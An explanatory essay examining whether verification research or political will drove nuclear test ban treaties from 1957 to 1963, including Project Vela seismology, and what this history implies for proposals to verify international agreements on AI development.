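# Verification research and nuclear treaties: which came first, and what AI policy debates draw from it

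## The question and why AI policy debates ask it

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Its best-known forms come from nuclear arms control, where seismometers pick up underground explosions, satellites photograph missile silos, and inspectors account for uranium. People who want governments to be able to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty disagree about what to learn from the nuclear record. Some say that scientists worked out how to monitor nuclear agreements before diplomats could sign them, and that AI needs the same head start. Others say that governments made the treaties when they wanted them, and that the technical work followed or made little difference.

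The argument gained urgency on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers fear that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, while competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the statement had 1,324 signatures by August 2. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signers Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's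 head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want only the option of a pause. Their request makes sense only if the tools take time to build and having them would change what governments can agree on. People usually cite nuclear history as evidence for both claims.

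### Terms

Verification research is technical work meant to make checking possible, cheaper or less intrusive. It can improve on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit places where a state has declared some activity or where others suspect a violation. It can also improve national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors a state uses to monitor another state without entering its territory. No method catches every violation, so governments speak of adequate verification, meaning verification that leaves no more doubt about cheating than they are willing to accept. In this debate, political will means a government's readiness to accept limits on itself in return for limits on others. A government's offers and concessions in negotiations are better evidence of that readiness than its speeches.

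Four pieces of nuclear history come up repeatedly in AI policy debates. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in 1958, scientists from East and West discussed how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Project Vela was the American research programme on detecting such tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use accounting, measurement and inspection to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

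### The case for starting early

The most detailed technical case is *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It sorts possible AI agreements by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources toward a common goal. They could also verify the sharing of chips or of knowledge about risks, if the sender can tolerate some misuse. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres may compute, which a slowdown would need, but they could after five years. They might also be able to verify a system for detecting AI emergencies by then, though they cannot today. Limits on AI-enabled weapons are hard to verify now and would still be hard to verify after five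 years.

The forecast for data centres depends on the following scheme. Hardware in the inspected country would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix which data a computer processed without revealing the data. The inspected state would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and checked. Software there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the computation had followed the rules, and release only the result. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and deploy verification hardware separate from the AI chips in as little as several months, whereas new features on the chips themselves would take years to spread. They make several worst-case assumptions, for instance that developers can split training across many small sites and that militaries will use the systems. Still, five years is an engineering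 judgment about a system that nobody had built at scale, and they say that the cost and difficulty of one version remain open questions.

They state flatly that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will, and their section on political will mostly lists reasons states might want agreements, such as the trade that common rules would open up, the expense of an arms race and the danger of preventive war. But they also argue that better verification makes more agreements possible, and they point to two earlier treaties. States held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had solved the verification problem. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The two conventions suggest that governments need verification research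 more when they think they could lose more from cheating.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, makes a similar argument. It lists substantial political will among the things still needed, and concludes that effective verification could catalyze agreements, as it had before. The report bases this historical claim on a 2017 article by Toivanen. Harack and colleagues also cite an article by Toivanen when they credit new ways of verifying missiles with opening the way to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The historical premise therefore rests on fewer independent sources than the number of reports repeating it would suggest.

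Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, makes the boldest use of the precedent. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, posted after the July statement, it credits verification technologies with enabling "extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". It presents Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment, a US–Soviet exercise of 1988, as models for AI, but doesn't show that either led to a treaty. Amodo also has a stake in the answer, since it is building a pilot verification system around a rack of Nvidia chips. The firm may still be right, but its post is better evidence of how people use the history than of what happened.

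Specialists outside the hardware business give similar advice. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and a co-author urge technical preparation "even if the political opportunity seems unlikely". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a team that includes American and Chinese authors, say verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

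### Doubts about the precedent

One objection accepts the goal of a treaty but denies that a lack of research is holding it up. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments with enough political will could monitor a slowdown now by low-tech means, though tools that protect secrets and withstand a hostile state would be nice to have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes low-tech monitoring in which inspectors visit data centres, count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks states could start almost immediately, but concedes that the physical access would require a tighter and more detailed agreement. Low-tech monitoring therefore saves research time but requires governments to reveal more, so they have to want the deal more to accept it.

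In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024), a political scientist writing about nuclear weapons, puts the question of why adversaries negotiate at all ahead of how to enforce a deal. A comparison of treaties by AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, gives this some support. The analysts scored agreements by the intensity of their verification. Treaties on high-risk matters scored on average 13.97 points above those on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. The analysts found that politics explained such outliers better than risk did. The Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though, because biology is also physically hard to monitor, since the same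 fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

That last example comes from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which takes a position between the camps. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a US–China agreement to declare and monitor large AI training runs. He writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. He assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress, and he admits that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would not. Instruments also cannot settle what counts as adequate verification. They have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and opponents of a deal can treat every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

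Daley adds that better monitoring tools can make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same records. An inspected state that fears this shares less information. Doubts about its compliance then grow, and hawks on the other side demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley still wants joint technical testing to begin before treaty positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and warns that verification work for AI cannot take that long.

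Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison. Treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is in their view a category error, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. (A note to the article discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, with editing by the authors.) They expect China to join an agreement only for advantage and to cheat on it, and they want the United States to deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and talent instead. Their historical evidence concerns enforcement more than detection. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to act. If so, better detection would not have saved that treaty,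 but the example doesn't show that monitoring AI is impossible, which is a separate, technical claim. Harack and colleagues would answer that claim by pointing to the chips, which are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms.

Governments have at least put AI on their agenda, though discussing it is far from accepting limits on it. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.

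### Four claims that people run together

"Verification research came before the treaties" can mean several independent things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research came first | Technical work on monitoring predates the negotiations or the signing | Negotiators settled the terms before anyone had worked out how to check them |
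| Research made a treaty possible | Governments that already wanted a treaty named monitoring as the obstacle, and signed once the technical gap had closed | They signed with the gap still open, or the gap closed and they still didn't sign |
| Research decided what the treaty covered | The treaty banned what states could monitor at the time and left out what they could not | It left out activities that existing instruments could have monitored well enough |
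| Political will produced the research | Money and staff arrived after leaders had decided to explore a treaty | They arrived earlier, or for another purpose such as intelligence |

Dates can show only whether research came before a treaty, not what effect it had. A government might pay for research because it wants a treaty, and the research might then remove the last obstacle. In that case, political will led to the research, and the research made the treaty possible. A government might also fund research to delay a decision, in which case the early date reflects a lack of will. Research can even lead to a narrower treaty by exposing gaps in monitoring that negotiators had overlooked. This matters for AI policy because people who cite this history to argue for funding verification research today must show that the earlier research not only came first but also changed whether governments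 signed or what they signed.

### Why a willing state may still refuse inspectors

Daley takes the first of his warnings from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. They ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, since arming is expensive and both sides would often do better with such an agreement. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections, but it holds back because inspectors can learn more than whether it is complying. A visit meant to show that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

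In their model one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming a bad bet, which they call the transparency requirement. With some notation simplified, it reads:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an arms effort that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds within one period, and δ is the weight the states put on the future. S is the surplus the deal creates over what the two states would have after it collapsed. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the value W of being newly armed, minus the value V of being caught and punished, minus the cost k of arming. Better detection raises τ, which raises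 the left side.

The other condition, the security requirement, limits how much monitoring the inspected state can allow. Past some point, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. No agreement works if one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow. If monitoring revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

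Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly stocked its forces were. In the 1960s a proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed. The similar SALT I talks later succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

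The INF case is the best support here for the view that technical work can make a treaty possible. But the Soviet position changed in the same years, which makes the effect of the technical work hard to isolate. Political leaders in Moscow had concluded that their military's objections to inspection served mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The model also assumes that conflict always destroys value, so a deal always has a gain to share. Sceptics dispute this. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government determined to gain superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, and that domestic quarrels over arms control mostly reflect the underlying trade-off. Dodge and Hochberg would not accept this for AI, and Daley accepts it only as an assumption. If a government expects to win outright, and its rival can offer nothing to compensate it for giving up that victory, there may be no gain to share.

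### A worked illustration

A simpler sum shows how research and political will interact. The numbers are invented and the formula is not Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose a state signs if

$$B - pL - E > 0$$

where B is its gain from mutual restraint, p the chance that the rival cheats undetected, L the loss if that happens, and E the cost of exposing its own secrets to monitoring.

Suppose B is 10, L is 12 and E is 3. If p is 0.8, the result is 10 − 9.6 − 3 = −2.6, and the state refuses. If research cuts p to 0.3, the result is 10 − 3.6 − 3 = +3.4, and the state signs, even though its wishes have not changed. A smaller advance, to a p of 0.6, would have left the result at −0.2, and the state would still have refused. Research can therefore make progress for years without producing a treaty.

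Now let B be 2. Even with perfect detection, where p is zero, the sum is 2 − 0 − 3 = −1, so research that only improves detection cannot produce a treaty. Research that also protects secrets might, because cutting E to 1 would raise the sum with perfect detection to +1. If B falls to zero or below, no technical advance of either kind is enough.

Rearranging the formula gives (B − E) / L as the largest chance of undetected cheating that the state will accept. With the starting numbers, that is 7/12, or about 0.58. This is a simple model of adequate verification, and most of it is political, since B and L depend on what a government wants and fears. If B rises from 10 to 13, the limit rises to about 0.83, and the state signs with p still at 0.8 and no new research.

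Both governments have to reach a positive sum. The formula ignores the fact that good monitoring also discourages cheating in practice, but it does show why a signed treaty is little evidence of what caused it. Either better instruments or a stronger wish for agreement can lead to a signature, and the only way to tell which changed is to compare the record of what governments offered with what their instruments could do at the time.

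## What the negotiating record shows: the test ban, 1957 to 1963

### Controls first or a ban first

From 1946 the United States held that an arms agreement without adequate controls was worthless. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and arrange controls afterwards, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats both positions as sincere. The Soviet Union saw verification without disarmament as close to espionage.

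Fallout, not progress in monitoring, first pushed the two governments toward a test ban. In 1954 an American test equal to 15 million tons of TNT contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. Many physicians and biologists then warned of worldwide genetic damage, and *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) calls this danger the first rationale for a ban. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet delegation surprised the others by offering to accept control posts, the monitoring stations of a future international network, on Soviet soil before anyone signed a ban. It also offered a two- to three-year halt in testing and accepted a British suggestion to form technical working groups.

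When Moscow made that offer, nobody had yet set off a fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The United States set off the first, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier, on September 19, 1957. American test managers had turned to underground testing partly because they sometimes had to wait up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Rainier showed how a country could go on testing without fallout. It also created the hardest monitoring problem, because only seismic waves reveal a deep explosion at a distance, and earthquakes make seismic waves too.

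Early in 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe whether the United States could monitor a test ban. The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It also judged that a ban carried small risks and large political advantages, and that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead. These were partly political judgments, but the panel had no diplomats. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the fullest history of the negotiations, reports that it had no seismologist either. The panel's only underground data came from the Rainier test. Edward Teller, a weapons physicist and a leading opponent of a ban, objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

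Bulganin, the Soviet premier, had meanwhile proposed a halt to all tests from January 1, 1958. On March 31 of that year, the Supreme Soviet announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union had finished a very large test series nine days before, and an American series was due within weeks. Eisenhower called the announcement a gimmick, but he needed to respond to it.

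Eisenhower answered on April 8 with a letter proposing technical studies. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter records that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, discussed by telephone that morning whether the letter's wording meant studies of how to inspect a test halt. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused at first. He objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, and that the two sides should reach political agreement before experts met. Eisenhower tried again on April 28 in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), writing that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

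Moscow took the sentence to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would fill in the details, while Washington meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The letter allows both readings. It promises that a treaty could start working soon after ratification if the practical side was ready, but it also says the studies would not prejudice either side's position on timing. Khrushchev accepted on May 9, and Eisenhower's reply of May 24 noted that he had done so "at least partially".

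Sources disagree about why the United States made the offer. Time reported in 1958 that it rested on the science advisers' new finding that inspection was feasible, though not foolproof. Jacobson and Stein say that Eisenhower acted solely on Dulles's advice and that the proposal solved an immediate tactical problem. Both accounts may be partly right, since the finding made an offer safer at a time when the Soviet halt to testing had made one urgent.

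### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. Washington sent three scientists as delegates, chosen to balance opinions on a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed one, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. Dulles told reporters that he did not expect them to need political guidance, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Moscow had evidently prepared for a negotiation. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the Western scientists seem not to have realised at the start that diplomats would build on whatever they agreed.

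The experts agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the oceans, which produce sound waves and radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder. The Western scientists trusted only one method of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every distant seismometer should first record an upward movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. This method works only if enough stations receive a clear signal, so the number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify.

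| Plan | Control posts | How its designers set the number | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By the distance at which posts could hear atmospheric tests, with existing seismic stations as a supplement | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| American estimate | About 650 | By requiring a clear first movement at five stations | Identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
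| British compromise | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | By the American method, but with a higher threshold | Recognises as natural 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion |

The conference adopted a system close to the compromise that William Penney, the head of the British delegation, had presented. The Western experts cut their network by about three-quarters because they raised the yield at which it had to work well from one kiloton to five. Nobody had found a cheaper way to monitor one-kiloton tests. How large a secret test a government can tolerate is a political question, and the American scientists had no instructions on it. Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether the compromise posed an acceptable risk, but could not get an assurance.

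The 90% figure meant that the network would identify nine in ten of the stronger earthquakes as earthquakes, not that it would catch nine in ten secret tests. The other tenth came to 20 unexplained events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to rule out explosions. The experts accepted inspection in principle but left open who could order it. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a control commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto.

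*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's inside account for the Central Intelligence Agency, lists three major Soviet political concessions at Geneva. Moscow accepted sampling flights over its territory in its own aircraft with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 manned posts on its soil, and the principle of inspection. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union had no plan at the time to test secretly, because it had pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, whereas a country planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since a government that wanted few foreigners on its territory also had reason to claim that a small network would be highly sensitive.

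The final report called "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible, within stated limits. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists advising Eisenhower and Dulles let their hopes for a more orderly world weaken the qualifications the evidence required. If so, the wish for a treaty helped shape the technical advice as well as being shaped by it.

### From agreement among experts to deadlock

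The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that negotiations begin on October 31. He offered to halt American testing for one year from the start of the talks if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. This is the clearest case in the record of a technical finding influencing a government's decision. Eisenhower had insisted that scientists agree on monitoring before diplomats met, so he could hardly refuse to talk once they had. He made any extension of the halt depend on a working control system and on progress in other areas of disarmament. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the two months before the talks were due to begin.

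The diplomats spent their first three weeks arguing over an agenda, then went on without one. The Soviet Union offered a treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network. The United States and Britain rejected it because it specified no control organisation and no sanctions. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from their Hardtack II tests. The data suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had assumed. A new round of expert talks late that year ended without agreement.

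Senator Albert Gore had already proposed a way around the underground problem in November 1958, which was to ban only atmospheric tests. He thought the United States could monitor these with its own instruments. In April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev and offered an atmospheric ban as a first step, though still with international controls. Khrushchev refused because it would have let the United States go on testing underground and in space.

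In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, as well as underground tests whose seismic signal reached magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons. It also wanted roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March Moscow accepted the threshold and joint research to lower it, but insisted on a halt to smaller tests as well and named no inspection quota. This brought the two sides closer but did not solve the problem of small explosions. They also still disagreed over whether the Soviet Union should have 21 control posts or 15, and Moscow wanted no inspections while the first posts were being built, which would take about four years.

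President Kennedy's administration presented the first complete American draft treaty in April 1961. Eisenhower's administration had a draft, but his agencies could not agree to present it and he had not made them. Moscow now offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted 20, and complained that France, which had begun testing in 1960, was a serious obstacle. On August 28 Washington offered to drop the threshold in return for more posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its own testing halt and began its largest test series yet, which included an explosion of about 58 megatons. It had clearly been preparing for some time, so the August concession probably had no chance. In September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, unsuccessfully proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would monitor for itself. The Geneva talks ended on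 January 29, 1962.

When negotiations resumed that March in a committee of 18 nations, the two sides had nearly swapped technical arguments. The Soviet Union, which had earlier defended the 1958 experts' report against new data, now said that detection had improved so much that each country could monitor even underground tests from outside. The Western powers, which had introduced the new data, now cited the report as proof that a ban needed an international system. Each government had kept its basic position on foreign inspectors and changed its technical arguments to support it.

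On August 27, 1962, the West offered two draft treaties. The comprehensive draft provided for an international commission and inspections. It didn't specify the number of inspections, but the delegates said it would be lower than before. Findings from Project Vela had reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. The limited draft didn't ban most underground tests and needed no control system. James Goodby, who wrote much of the limited draft, told ADST, an American archive of interviews with diplomats, that early in 1962 he had stopped expecting a comprehensive ban. Moscow rejected the comprehensive draft because of the inspections and the limited one because it allowed underground testing.

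### Three inspections or seven

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and both leaders then said they hoped to settle the test ban. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, told a Soviet counterpart that the United States might accept eight to ten inspections a year. On December 19 Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote that Dean had said two to four, which Dean denied.

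Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, may have added to the confusion by telling Fedorov privately that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably lower its own number. Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he believed three would be enough, and that he felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. In February 1963 Washington came down to seven. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would reportedly have accepted six, and Wiesner thought five would be enough.

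Seismology could not settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Vela data suggested that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. Suppose there were 12, plus one secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 3/13 chance (23%) of reaching the test, and seven would have a 7/13 chance (54%). Better instruments could reduce the number of suspicious events, and intelligence could improve the choice of sites. But no instrument could show whether a 23% risk would deter Moscow, since that depended on what it hoped to gain from the test and what it feared would happen if caught. Even an inspection at the right site might fail, and Vela scientists told Congress that they could not estimate how often inspections would succeed.

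Daley uses the two numbers to illustrate a point he takes from Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification. For example, it was possible to muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, and both sides could argue about this without misstating the physics. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and the consequences of getting caught.

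The disagreement went beyond the gap of four inspections. The West also wanted to settle how inspections would work, and proposed an area of at most 500 square kilometres, up to six weeks on site, and Soviet aircraft to carry the inspectors. Moscow refused to discuss such details until Washington accepted its number. Goodby recalled that the Americans thought they might have gone down to five if the Soviet side had promised thorough inspections.

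Any agreement would also have needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark estimated that at most 57 senators would support the American proposal, ten short of the number needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even seven inspections were too few to deter cheating. Wiesner later doubted that the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive treaty with any number of inspections. If he was right, a compromise of five inspections would have produced a signed treaty that the Senate would not ratify.

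### Ten days in Moscow

The limited ban had much wider support. On May 27 Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the comprehensive proposal, introduced a resolution with 33 other senators urging a ban on tests that contaminated the air or oceans. The senators pointed out that the United States could already monitor such tests without inspectors on Soviet territory. On June 10 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On July 2 Khrushchev ruled out inspections but offered a ban covering the atmosphere, space and water. For the first time he did not demand a halt to underground tests as well.

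No new finding about monitoring explains this change. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, and the Soviet Communist Party published its grievances against the Chinese party on July 14, the day before the talks opened in Moscow. The Western delegates first tried for a comprehensive ban. They had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said all their seismologists were out of town or busy. After a few days the delegates gave up on a comprehensive ban and turned to the limited draft of August 1962.

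The negotiators spent two days on the treaty's withdrawal clause. They did not have to negotiate verification clauses because the treaty has none, and each party relies on its own national technical means. They initialled the text on July 25, and the three foreign ministers signed it on August 5.

The Joint Chiefs supported ratification on four conditions: extensive underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy agreed to these conditions, which Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later called "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, 1963, and the treaty entered into force in October. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

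### What moved the parties

The best argument for the experts is what their report led to. It gave Eisenhower grounds to begin negotiations, and the three powers' accompanying halt in testing lasted almost three years. Jacobson and Stein observe that once the talks had started, his divided administration found it almost impossible to break them off. The experts had also sorted tests by environment and found underground tests the hardest to identify, and the treaty divides tests in much the same way.

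Yet the treaty's scope did not match what instruments could detect. It banned tests in space, although a Pentagon panel had warned in 1962 that these would be difficult to detect. It permitted large underground tests, although the United States had detected and announced a Soviet one within a day in February 1962. A threshold treaty could have banned these large tests. The military's conditions for ratification suggest that they were also left out because the armed services wanted to keep testing.

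Political will is therefore a better explanation for the signing than for the opening of talks. The treaty used none of the posts, commissions or inspections that the experts and diplomats had argued about for five years. The West had offered an atmospheric ban without international controls in 1961 and a wider one in 1962, and Moscow signed once it dropped its demand about underground tests. However, Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismology could not adequately monitor underground tests did much to prevent a comprehensive ban.

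One case cannot show how much each influence mattered. The Cuban crisis, the split with China and Kennedy's public offer all pushed in the same direction between August 1962 and July 1963, and nobody can know whether Eisenhower would have found another way into negotiations in 1958 without the experts. The record of the talks also does not show whether seismology was the real obstacle to a comprehensive ban or a respectable reason for refusing one. That depends on whether the pessimistic estimates were correct and on what governments did once the instruments improved.

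## What the seismic measurements show: Project Vela and later checks

### A handful of explosions

To monitor an underground test ban, scientists needed to know how strong a seismic signal an explosion of a given yield produces, and how many earthquakes a year produce signals just as strong. Yield is an explosion's energy, measured in kilotons of TNT. Magnitude is the strength of the seismic signal on a logarithmic scale, where each additional unit means ten times as much ground motion. The number of earthquakes roughly triples with each half-unit drop in magnitude. An expert who puts the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion half a unit too low would therefore overestimate the number of earthquakes with similar signals by a factor of about three.

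The experts who met at Geneva in 1958 had data from only one underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test. Americans disagreed even about how far away it had been recorded. The Atomic Energy Commission first said 250 miles (about 400 kilometres), then, after scientists protested, accepted a record from Alaska and raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan instrument picked up many other signals of the same strength that day. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's, so a single station could not have shown which signal came from the bomb.

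The Hardtack II tests of October 1958 gave seismologists a little more data. Richards and Zavales count eight underground explosions, of which only Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons) produced data good enough to judge the proposed network. Barth counts seven, five of them useful. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, and that the number of earthquakes that might match an explosion of a given yield was ten to fifteen times as large as they had thought. They also found that the first movement of the ground had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, not twice. On these figures, the Geneva network would reach its 90% standard only at about 20 kilotons, not 5.

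In 1959, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress a revised estimate of how many earthquakes a year the network would be unable to tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. The Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100. Romney expected 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

### The theory of the big hole

Theoretical work also reduced confidence in detection. An ordinary underground test permanently deforms the surrounding rock. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the explosion produces much weaker seismic waves outside the site. Physicists at the RAND Corporation worked this out at Teller's suggestion and called it decoupling. One of them, Albert Latter, calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal up to 300-fold, lowering its magnitude by about 2.5. According to Barth, an explosion 20 times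 as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could therefore go undetected by the network.

Later work supported the principle that a cavity weakens an explosion's seismic signal, but not the full 300-fold reduction. In March 1959 an American panel estimated that a cavity could probably cut the apparent yield tenfold. Project Cowboy's chemical explosions in cavities the next year also gave a factor below 300. Romney was still telling Congress in 1963 that a factor of 200 was possible.

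Digging a cavity to muffle an explosion was slow and expensive. In 1962 the planners of Project Dribble expected a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity. A cheating government would also have had to hide the work. Even so, *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treats muffled explosions of a few kilotons as one of the hardest remaining monitoring problems.

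### Two formulas for the same explosions

Soviet, American and British scientists argued over this in Technical Working Group 2, which met in Geneva in November and December 1959. The Soviet experts objected to the American seismographs because they did not match the 1958 specifications. They also wanted to leave out readings from the "shadow zone", a belt roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. Leaving those readings out raised the average magnitude. For Blanca, the Americans calculated 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1.

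Each side then fitted a line relating magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons. Barth gives the American and Soviet versions as

$$M = 3.65 + \log Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log Y$$

The table below compares them with three formulas that Richards and Zavales report. Richards and Zavales attribute the first to Romney, citing an October 1960 paper. This formula differs from the one Barth says Romney defended at Geneva, so either Romney changed his mind within a year or the two histories describe different calculations.

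| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 (Barth) | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 (Barth) | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Romney, 1960: 3.9 + (2/3) log Y (Richards and Zavales) | 3.90 | 4.37 | 4.77 |
| Nevada test site, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y (Richards and Zavales) | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
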